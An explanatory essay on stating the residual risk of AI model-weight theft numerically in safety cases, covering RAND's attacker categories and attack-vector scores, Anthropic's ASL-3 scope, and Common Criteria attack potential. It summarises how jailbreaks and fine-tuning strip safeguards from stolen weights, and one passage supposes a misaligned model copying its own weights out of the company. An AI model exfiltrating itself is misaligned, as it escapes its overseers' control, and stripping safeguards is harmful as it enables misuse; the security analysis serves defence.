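# Stating the remaining risk of AI model-weight theft in numbers within a safety case

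## Why a safety case depends on the weights staying secure

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that are set during training and that the model uses to compute every answer. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored as a file, which for a leading model runs to several terabytes, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mentions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

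A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers of the most capable models have begun to write them, usually about a model that runs on machines the developer controls. Theft puts a second copy on machines the developer does not control, where the rest of the argument may no longer hold. A safety case therefore needs to address theft, and companies have mostly done this by stating that they meet a particular security standard. Whether they could state the remaining risk as a number instead is a harder question.

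### What a thief has and a customer does not

Customers use a commercial model by sending text to the company's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. Because the weights stay on those servers, the company can intervene at many points. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with six safeguards against customers who want help with large-scale harm. Some of them concern jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its restrictions. The last column below follows from where each safeguard operates.

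| Safeguard | Where it operates | After a theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Inside the weights | Comes with the copy, but the thief can train it away |
| Identity checks on customers | Sign-up process | Gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate models on the company's servers | Gone |
| Account bans and reports to the police | Customer accounts | Gone |
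| Cash rewards for reported jailbreaks | The company's dealings with outside testers | Cannot help with the stolen copy |
| Patches every 24 hours | The company's own copy and filters | Never reach the stolen copy |

Someone who steals a model's weights can soon remove its refusal training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites work in which training on relatively few examples removed such safeguards and left the model's capabilities intact.

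Much of the protection against a model's misuse can sit outside its weights, as two Anthropic products show. In the summer of 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the general public but kept Mythos 5 for invited organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report by the security blog ai.rud.is. They differ in what their filters cover. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 without any filters.

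The company also can't see what people do with a stolen copy of the model, because their requests don't pass through its systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, which put more than 13 million exchanges through Claude to train its own model on the answers. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the campaign while it was still running. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also come from what the company could observe of its own models in use.

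The company also cannot take back a stolen copy. In April 2026, ai.rud.is reports, contractors at data-labelling firms used a software flaw to get an access key, and for about two weeks they could reach models that included the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which ended the matter because they never had the weights. It could not have shut out someone who did. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations, since a thief has no reputation or customers to protect.

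How much a theft adds to the danger depends on which models are already openly available. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, stealing a two-year-old model would give the thief little that open-weight models don't already provide. Stealing a current model would give the thief a lead of months over them, and stealing an unreleased one could give a longer lead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model of this kind and no current plan to release it externally. Unless that changes, outsiders have no lawful way to get it.

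Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes the legitimate routes to an unrestricted model, for example through stricter customer checks. If Anthropic is right, every improvement in the service's safeguards makes securing the weights more important.

### Claim, argument, evidence

Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Carmakers, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

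Every safety case has three parts. The claim is the statement the author wants the reader to accept. The evidence is what the author offers in support, such as test results or records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and authors tend to neglect it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI example for claiming that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack and citing evidence, but giving no argument to connect the two.

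Here is a short case of the usual kind, with invented figures as an illustration.

- **Claim:** our filters block people who want the model's help with biological weapons.
- **Argument:** every request passes through the filters. Skilled testers rarely got a harmful request past them. Real attackers are less skilled than the testers, so they will rarely succeed either.
- **Evidence:** records of 40 testers who spent 2,000 hours trying and obtained three useful answers.

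The evidence is respectable, and it supports the second sentence of the argument. But the first sentence, that every request passes through the filters, is true only while the model runs solely on the company's servers. The safety case contains no evidence that the model will stay there. Another 2,000 hours of testing would not provide any, because the testers were attacking the filters, and a thief with the weights can run the model without them.

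The outline by Clymer and colleagues is more careful but has the same gap. Its main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support this: that the assistant poses no such risk except by helping novices along one specified route, that the safeguards keep this route below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place for the whole deployment. Nearly all the detailed sub-claims support the second claim. A theft would not affect that claim, since it begins with "if safeguards are kept in place", but would invalidate the other two. The novices in the outline have less than $30,000 each, while whoever steals the weights may have much more. The outline also relies on the developer correcting its deployment within about a month of seeing risk rise, which the developer cannot do when someone else controls the deployment.

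Anthropic's public documents address theft explicitly. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) combines measures against misuse and measures against theft in a single standard. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the ways someone might get sustained help with a biological or chemical weapon, and two of them begin with stolen weights. In one, the thief uses the model privately. In the other, the thief circulates a version without safeguards and a weapon-maker picks it up. Anthropic judges the second unlikely, partly because it expects to notice the distribution and shut it down. That is a fair point about public distribution, but it doesn't apply to private use. For private use, the report relies on the difficulty of the theft, which it calls "very challenging for the majority of attackers", and on an appendix that lists ten security controls. The public text therefore contains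 the claim and some of the evidence, but little argument connecting the ten controls to any particular degree of difficulty.

Part of the explanation may be institutional. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, and they regard attempts to merge the two with some suspicion. One reason for suspicion is that an attacker may study a reactor and choose a night when few staff are on duty, whereas a worn pump fails without any intent. But an AI developer cannot treat the two subjects separately, because its safety argument fails if its security fails.

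### The risk that is left over

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safety measures are in place. Residual theft risk, the part that comes from someone stealing the weights, is never zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats some residual risks as unavoidable in a safety case and examines how a reader can still gain confidence in it. Developers' published safety frameworks commonly call for an analysis of residual risk, or a safety case, after mitigation, but they typically set no explicit numerical limit. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with aviation and nuclear power.

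A safety case does not produce a risk estimate by itself. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of its outcome. They separate arguing that a system is safe from estimating how likely and how severe each path to harm is, and they want the estimates to inform the argument. For theft, this means first estimating how likely someone is to steal the weights, then arguing that this likelihood is tolerable.

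There are three natural ways to express the result. Take an imaginary developer, Larkfield, with one model to protect. All its figures are illustrations.

- By attacker category: Larkfield's security would stop a criminal gang but not a leading state intelligence agency (RAND has a five-step scale for this).
- By cost: an attacker should expect to spend $40 million to obtain Larkfield's weights, failed attempts included.
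- By probability: there is a 3% chance that at least one attempt by anyone to steal Larkfield's weights succeeds in the next twelve months.

All three could be true of Larkfield at once, but knowing two of them isn't enough to work out the third. For instance, a price of $40 million doesn't show how many people are willing to pay it.

### What the claim has to specify

The sentences about Larkfield are all still too vague to check. A useful claim has to specify five things, beginning with the model. Product names don't reliably identify a model, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same weights under two names. Anthropic protects its more capable models more strongly than the rest, so "our weights are secure" would lump together two levels of protection. The claim should also cover every place where the weights are kept. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, noted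 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A figure calculated for the data centre would leave out those copies.

The claim must also specify which attackers it covers. "The majority of attackers" counts attackers regardless of skill, and most are not very skilled. The same Anthropic report is more informative when it lists what its protections do not cover: state programmes that specifically target the company, and sophisticated insiders. It defines these insiders as people who have persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. If the feared harm is one that only a state would attempt, the claim gives no assurance against it.

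A probability of theft has no meaning unless it comes with a period. Suppose Larkfield's 3% a year stayed constant and each year were independent of the last. The chance of a theft would then be about 0.25% over one month and about 14% over five years, and the company could truthfully quote either figure. In practice the rate will not stay constant. Anthropic expects defence to get harder as computing sites multiply and attackers benefit from better models, so a long forecast deserves less trust than a short one. The period should also run for as long as the weights exist and remain dangerous, which may be well after the company stops selling the model.

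A safety case's definition of theft should cover compressed copies and copies made by insiders, as well as an outsider taking the complete file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a heavily compressed copy can work almost as well as the original, so a definition limited to exact and complete copies is too narrow. An employee with legitimate access may also make a copy without breaking into anything, and a claim about resistance to intruders would not cover that. In a policy framework, Anthropic lists "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" as a critical safety incident. This wording covers an insider who takes a copy, but doesn't specify how much of the file must be taken. Training a rival model on a service's answers, as MiniMax did, can transfer much of a model's ability, but it is better counted separately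 because no weights are taken and the defences are different.

Finally, a safety case should state how confident its author is in the estimated probability of theft. Five specialists who all say 3% can produce the same headline figure as five whose answers range from 0.5% to 12%, but a regulator should treat the two differently. Developers can admit to lower confidence when they choose to. Axios quoted Anthropic as writing in August 2026 that it was "less confident in this assessment" of its unreleased Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. That statement was about what the model can do, and a theft estimate needs the same kind of statement beside it.

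With all five in place, Larkfield's claim might read as follows, still using invented figures. There is a 3% probability that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, any outsider, or any employee acting without permission, will obtain a working copy of the weights of Larkfield's Model A, whole or compressed, from any place where the company keeps them. Five specialists estimated this probability separately, and their answers ranged from 0.5% to 12%.

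## What a pass-or-fail security claim says and leaves out

Developers' published claims about theft rarely look like Larkfield's. Most are pass-or-fail claims, in which the company states only whether it meets a security standard. In that format, Larkfield would write only that its weights meet Standard X, which protects against criminal gangs.

The clearest merit of a pass-or-fail claim is that an outsider can check it. Under the standard that Anthropic activated in 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires. An auditor can pull a hundred requests from the log and count those that lack a second approval. Nobody can audit Larkfield's 3% figure that way, because a year without a theft is likely at both 3% and 0.3% and so barely helps to distinguish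 them.

Pass-or-fail checks catch even small failures. Anthropic (2026) admits in the change log for its safety policy that it once finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. A claim of "low risk" is too vague to reveal a lapse like that. But an audit mostly establishes whether a company did what it promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review does not establish whether the procedures would stop a thief.

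A pass-or-fail requirement also gives engineers a specific target. They know what to build if told to require a second approval, but not if told to reduce the annual theft probability from 3% to 2%. Some targets measure effort more than protection, though. For example, the 2025 standard anticipated that 5–10% of staff would work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles.

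A published standard is also hard to adjust after the fact. A company can persuade its experts to lower an estimate from 3% to 2% in an unrecorded meeting, but to loosen a public standard it has to edit a public document, and Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions. This firmness can also discourage a company from declaring that it has crossed a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives this incentive as one of the reasons for the company's 2026 policy rewrite, since crossing a threshold under the old policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

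### One verdict, May 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 standard, or ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed the standard, but it could not rule that out. The security part commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic specifies which attackers it has in mind. The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out:

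- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new chain of attacks or by turning an employee;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed);
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, widened the policy's insider exclusion by amending a footnote, a revision the company called minor. According to the change log, the earlier policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

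Excluding sophisticated insiders matters more than it may seem, because "sophisticated" here refers to access to the systems that process the weights, not skill. Anthropic counts only insiders without such access as basic. Among its own staff, the standard therefore covers only those who would have to break in. The second-approval rule is still an obstacle for staff who already have access, but a pass doesn't show whether the rule would stop them.

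The company's change of wording just before it declared a pass could be read charitably, as a correction to match what it had built, or as a lowering of the standard so that it could pass. The public record fits both readings, though one merit of the format is that it leaves a public record to argue over.

Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded the targeted state programmes and the ten or so groups because the company expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a different reason, writing in its risk report that defending against nation-states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A safety case can use the 2025 reason, because theft by a state adds little risk if the state gains nothing dangerous from the weights. In 2026 Anthropic conceded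 that these attackers might succeed but left open how much harm would follow.

The same report dropped the lists of required controls that had helped make the standard checkable. Earlier policies defined ASL-3 by those lists and a general goal. Anthropic kept the goal but had come to find the lists "overly rigid". The report still describes ten controls, and under the new policy the company must either follow the practices it describes or report noteworthy deviations. But an auditor now compares the company's practices with its own latest description rather than a list fixed in advance.

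The August 2026 risk report did not change the scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop nation-state attackers with new zero-day chains. It also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and did not identify the six. Redaction is defensible because the caveats might help a thief, but it leaves readers unable to judge how well more than half of the controls work.

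August's report also uses the claim to address misalignment. Anthropic lists weight security among the measures that would block a misaligned model, which might try to copy itself out of the company. The ASL-3 list of attackers does not include the model itself. However, Anthropic's current policy describes insiders as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and a model running on the machines that process its own weights would seem to fit the access-based definition of one.

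In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) complains that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3". That may be unfair to the engineers, because Anthropic may have considerably tightened its limits on outgoing data since May 2025, when it called them "preliminary". These limits are meant to make copying a huge file slow and conspicuous. Attackers also have better tools than they had then. The pass-or-fail verdict reflects neither change, because it has only two values and the company has reported the same one for fifteen months.

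### A frequency for jailbreaks, adjectives for theft

The February report lists eight routes to a chemical or biological weapon. Threat variants 5 and 6 begin with stolen weights, which are either used privately or circulated, and Anthropic describes both without numbers. It does give a frequency for the variant it considers most likely, a publicly known jailbreak that works across the whole subject without making the model's answers much worse. It expects such jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

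Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the figure and the evidence that informed it. In a public contest against an earlier version of the filters, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four did so on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic also expected that it could often fix a newly discovered jailbreak in one to ten days. The report states no formula for deriving the frequency from these numbers, so it remains a judgement. For illustration, one such jailbreak every 50 days, each taking five to ten days to fix, would produce a frequency of one day in five to ten.

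Because Anthropic had forecast a frequency, it could later compare the forecast with events. One day in every five to ten is 18 to 36 days over six months. In February 2026, the company knew of no such day in more than six months, although it admitted that jailbreaks it had found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

From May 2025 to April 2026, ai.rud.is reports, about 50,000 outside workers who rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block biological weapons requests, in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had said in advance that if the filters were down and the model answered harmful requests, it would count this as like a jailbreak in circulation, but worse. It is debatable whether the lapse meets this condition, since the workers were vendors' staff rather than the general public and a retrospective review found no evidence of concerning misuse. Still, eleven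 months on one channel is much more than one day in five, and critics can argue about the size of the miss because Anthropic had stated a number. Anthropic revised its February risk rating for this category from "very low" to "low".

In May 2025 Anthropic believed that stealing the model weights would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers". By February 2026 it had changed this to "the majority of attackers", without explanation. An editor may have simply cut a word, or the security team may have grown less confident or thought that attackers had improved. If the company had written 95% in one year and 80% in the next, readers would have asked why.

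There are reasons for treating the two differently. People attack the filters constantly and in the open, and Anthropic's reward scheme for reported jailbreaks has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month. Attempts to steal the weights are presumably rarer, and the people behind them try to stay hidden. But Anthropic gave a rough frequency for jailbreaks, one part of the risk from weapons misuse, despite thin evidence. The report that introduced the figure warned that the overall risk could not be quantified in a way "grounded in solid real-world statistics", but the figure still turned out to be useful.

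### Does the standard cover a cloud company's staff?

Anthropic serves Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so people who work for other companies can physically reach machines that process the weights. The published list of attackers doesn't make clear whether the standard covers these people. A technician who steals the weights for a rival developer seems to fall under corporate espionage, which is in scope, but also under sophisticated insiders, who are out of scope, because the technician has lasting access to the machines.

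In an online debate, critics took the broad reading, on which cloud staff are in scope, and argued that Anthropic was then probably failing its own standard. An Anthropic employee replied that, as they understood it, the standard does cover partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and that the company was highly protected against them too. The employee said this was a personal impression, that others made the decision, and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

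On this reading, whether Anthropic passes depends on who counts as "authorised". A technician who opens a server cabinet without permission to access the weights is in scope, but a colleague with that permission may not be. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protections against insiders, but this requirement covers the partners' procedures and doesn't specify which of their employees those procedures would stop. The critics and the employee could agree on every fact about the data centre and still disagree about whether Anthropic passes.

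A theft probability avoids that dispute because it includes the technician's chance of success, however the technician is classified. Whoever makes the estimate still has to remember to include the technician, and a list of attackers helps with that.

### What other frameworks promise

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest version when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard, security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (the fourth of RAND's five levels), for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

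The table compares this with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | What it promises | Against whom | Probability of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | To maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Most non-state attackers, and insiders without access to the weights | None |
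| OpenAI, April 2025 | Controls that meet the company's own "High" security standard, for models with "High" capability | Threats that the company identifies for itself | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommended security levels that rise with a model's capabilities | The attackers that correspond to RAND's levels 2 to 4 | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Each developer sets a security goal and takes measures to meet it | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects | None |

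Google DeepMind's version is the easiest to interpret because RAND has published a description of the attackers that level 2 is supposed to withstand. OpenAI's version depends most on the company's own judgement of which threats matter. The EU Code requires a developer to include insiders in its goal but leaves the developer to describe them, and Anthropic's experience shows how much that description can matter.

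In its 2026 policy, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, where it used to ask for a fixed level. It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The change makes compliance somewhat harder to check without adding the precision of a number.

### Why a pass does not add up to a total

Suppose a regulator wants a single figure for the risk that a developer's models cause a catastrophe. The argument against using pass-or-fail claims to produce that figure is as follows.

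1. The total adds up the contributions of all the routes to harm, and theft is one of them.
2. Theft's contribution depends on the chance that somebody, whoever they are, obtains the weights during the period.
3. For attackers within its scope, a pass-or-fail claim implies that this chance is low, but not how low.
4. For attackers outside its scope, the claim gives no information about the chance.
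5. The claim therefore sets no useful upper limit on theft's contribution, or on the total.

Larkfield could describe itself as highly protected against most attackers whether its risk of theft was low or high. Suppose attackers within scope have a 0.5% chance of success over the year and those outside it have a 1% chance (the figures are again illustrations). If the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 1.5%. If the chances are instead 5% and 20%, the result is 24%, sixteen times as high. A regulator who has only Larkfield's description cannot tell which of these risks it faces.

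A defender of the standard can accept the fourth premise but deny that it matters. If the excluded attackers could do no extra harm with the weights, their thefts add nothing to the total, however likely they are. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025, and the argument is somewhat persuasive for a state with its own weapons laboratories. It doesn't apply to insiders, because an employee who steals a copy has no such laboratory. It is also weak for threat variant 6, in which the thief and the weapon-maker are different people, because a state that gains little from the weights could still let them leak to someone they would help much more.

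The other reply is that nobody meant these claims to support a figure for total risk. Anthropic described its 2025 reading of the companion standard on misuse as "largely qualitative", which meant finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It also stated that confident quantitative claims about catastrophic harm through misuse were not yet feasible. On this view, ASL-3 is not defective for lacking a risk estimate, just as a rule requiring seat belts is not defective for lacking a forecast of road deaths.

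That is a fair defence of the standard as it stood in May 2025, but it has become harder to sustain because Anthropic now uses the theft claim to support a risk rating. Its policy requires an analysis of the risk that remains for each threat after mitigations, followed by an overall assessment, and its change log describes the resulting reports as ones "that quantify risk across all our deployed models". In February, the theft claim helped support a rating of "very low but not negligible". As thezvi points out, no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". Because theft is described as "very challenging", a reader cannot work out how much easier it would have to become before the rating changed.

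## Security stated by attacker category

A developer can improve on "very challenging" by stating which attackers its security would stop. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale of attacker categories from RAND's (2024) report on securing model weights. The scale has five categories, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5. Each description gives a rough upper limit on what an attack in that category can draw on.

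| Category | People and skill | Time | Budget | What they start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
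| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: insider threats | Much less expertise than the syndicate | Not specified | Much less than the syndicate | Significant access, such as a senior researcher has |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
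| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND classifies operations, so the same organisation can appear in several categories. An attack by a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when the target is a low priority for the group. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few they prioritise most. A developer therefore can't use the scale to claim it is safe from a particular country without judging how much that country wants the weights.

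Each attacker category has a security level with the same number. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateur attempts, and an SL3 system can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders. At SL2 and SL4, RAND requires only that the system likely thwart *most* operations in the category. The wording is weakest at SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

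RAND also gives each level a benchmark that lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Under SL2, the weights are stored only on servers. SL3 adds two independent layers of security and a restricted software interface that makes the weights hard to copy, even for authorised staff. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for production use, a completely isolated network.

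"We are at SL3" can mean that the company has installed the measures on RAND's list or that it would probably stop a crime syndicate. An auditor can check only whether the measures are installed. RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### What RAND kept and changed in 2026

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2024 scale to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, which can leak in a conversation as well as in a file. It reprints the 2024 definitions of the categories and levels unchanged. The scale now has two sets of levels, WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights, because a company might reasonably want level 4 for one and level 2 for the other.

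RAND's 2024 definitions of attacker categories for weight theft have not changed, but they define the lower categories mostly by people, time and money, and better tools now let the same person do more with the same $10,000. RAND anticipated some of this by marking seven methods of attack, including social engineering, as liable to change very rapidly. It did not mark the discovery of new software flaws, but by 2026 Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5 because of its skill at hacking. A system that could likely thwart OC2 attackers in 2024 may no longer do so, even if the system and the definition are unchanged.

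### Thirty-eight attack vectors, scored from 1 to 5

RAND came closest to putting numbers on the attacker categories in a table of 38 attack vectors, which are methods that help an attacker reach the weights. The vectors fall into nine groups, from unpatched software to bribery. With the help of experts, RAND scored each vector for each category. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Seven of the 38 rows illustrate the range.

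| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
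| Side-channel attacks (reading signals that equipment leaks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores of a developer's likely attackers cannot be used to calculate a theft probability, because of how the scores are defined.

Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with security at about SL1. If the vector is a way of defeating a particular defence, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack than this average company, but the table doesn't show how much harder. Success means only that the attack directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also accounts for whether the vulnerability exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and danger. It is based on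 whoever in the category is best at that attack, so one score in the OC3 column may be for a gang and the next for a disgruntled employee.

Two calculations for an OC1 amateur show what happens if someone ignores all this. Suppose the amateur has to trick an employee (score 3), expand the resulting access (2), and then find a poorly protected copy of the weights (2). Multiplying the lower ends of the three ranges gives 1.6%, and multiplying the upper ends gives 9.6%. RAND also points out that different vectors can act as independent paths to the weights, so suppose instead that each of the 38 is a complete route and the amateur tries them all. Three vectors have a score of 3 for OC1, seven have a 2 and the other 28 have a 1. Even with every range at its lower end and the 28 counted as zero, the chance that at least one vector works is 1 − 0.6³ × 0.8⁷, or about 95%.

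Neither answer is a theft probability. The 95% counts every useful step as a completed theft, which implies that almost any hobbyist with $1,000 could steal a company's model weights. The lower figures count some difficulties twice, because RAND's estimate for a step already allows for the attacker's ability to carry out the attacks that must come before it. For example, the score for expanding access already reflects the difficulty of getting in, so multiplying it by the score for tricking an employee counts that difficulty again. The steps also aren't independent, since a company that is careless about phishing is probably careless about spare copies too.

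RAND used the scores more modestly, to decide which security level each defence belongs in. A defence against a particular attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker category scores above 1, so it hardly matters whether a 3 should have been a 4. Eight vectors, including candidate placement and side-channel attacks, score 1 for the first three categories and higher for OC4, so defences against them are unnecessary at SL3 but necessary at SL4.

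The 2026 scores are even less like probabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, including six new ones such as looking over a researcher's shoulder. They asked 20 experts to rate feasibility as yes or no, then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. An attack could get the top score if all 20 experts thought it would work 30% of the time and called that feasible.

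This also makes it risky to compare the 2024 and 2026 results. In 2024, amateurs (OC1) scored 1 for software supply-chain attacks, which go through outside code that a company builds into its own. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts considered these attacks feasible even for amateurs. Amateurs may have improved, but RAND had also changed the scoring method and what was being stolen. The researchers added a comparison of attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences, which gives some idea of how an attack would go against a company that has those defences. This comparison is worth copying for weights.

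### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, instead rates each possible attack by the "attack potential" it requires. According to Common Criteria (2022), the evaluator assigns points for five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment that the attack needs. The evaluator then adds up the points, and a higher total means a harder attack.

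GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, summarises the point ranges in the general table. Time runs from 1 point for under a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team with several kinds of expert. Knowledge runs from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets, and opportunity runs from 0 to 10. Here are two imaginary attacks on the server that holds Larkfield's weights.

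| Factor | Outside team | Points | Employee | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | More than six months | 19 | Under a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Several kinds of expert | 8 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the server | Public information | 0 | Critical secrets | 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | | 12 |

On the general scale, an attack that scores 25 points or more is beyond "High", the top grade of attacker. The outside team's attack scores 27, but the easiest attack decides the result, and the employee's scores 12, in the second-lowest band, "Enhanced-Basic". Under one of the scheme's stricter grades, a product must resist attackers of "Moderate" potential. It fails if the evaluator finds any vulnerability that someone below High could exploit, so Larkfield fails because of the employee's attack. If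 Larkfield restricts that employee's access so tightly that the opportunity counts as difficult, the attack gains 10 points and reaches 22, which is in the High band. Larkfield would then pass, as far as this attack is concerned.

The scheme has two features that would be useful in a safety case, and Anthropic's public reports have nothing as specific. First, it defines "resistant" precisely, by the attacks that must not work. Second, if the evaluator happens to find a weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit, the report must list it as a residual vulnerability, even when the result is a pass.

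However, the points don't fit weight theft very well. The employee's attack gets 11 of its 12 points for secret knowledge, which the employee already has, so the real difficulty for this attacker is closer to 1 point. Evaluators may also exclude an attack if the product's surroundings prevent it, for example because only authorised people can physically reach the product. But a safety case for weights has to establish whether authorised people can be trusted, and this is a large part of its job. GlobalPlatform adds that existing ratings don't really consider attacks with several parts, and most weight thefts would have several.

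The smartcard version of the rating usefully distinguishes discovering an attack from carrying it out. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) awards points for each phase and adds them together, since an attack that took experts months to find may be easy to repeat once someone has published a script. Likewise, if another group has already found a flaw in cloud software that an AI developer uses, a thief can skip the discovery phase, and a total that includes points for discovery overstates the difficulty of the theft.

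The Common Criteria scheme doesn't convert points into a probability of success, so an attack with 22 points isn't necessarily half as likely to work as one with 11. Its grades therefore rank attacks, as RAND's categories do, but they allow time or access to offset a lack of skill.

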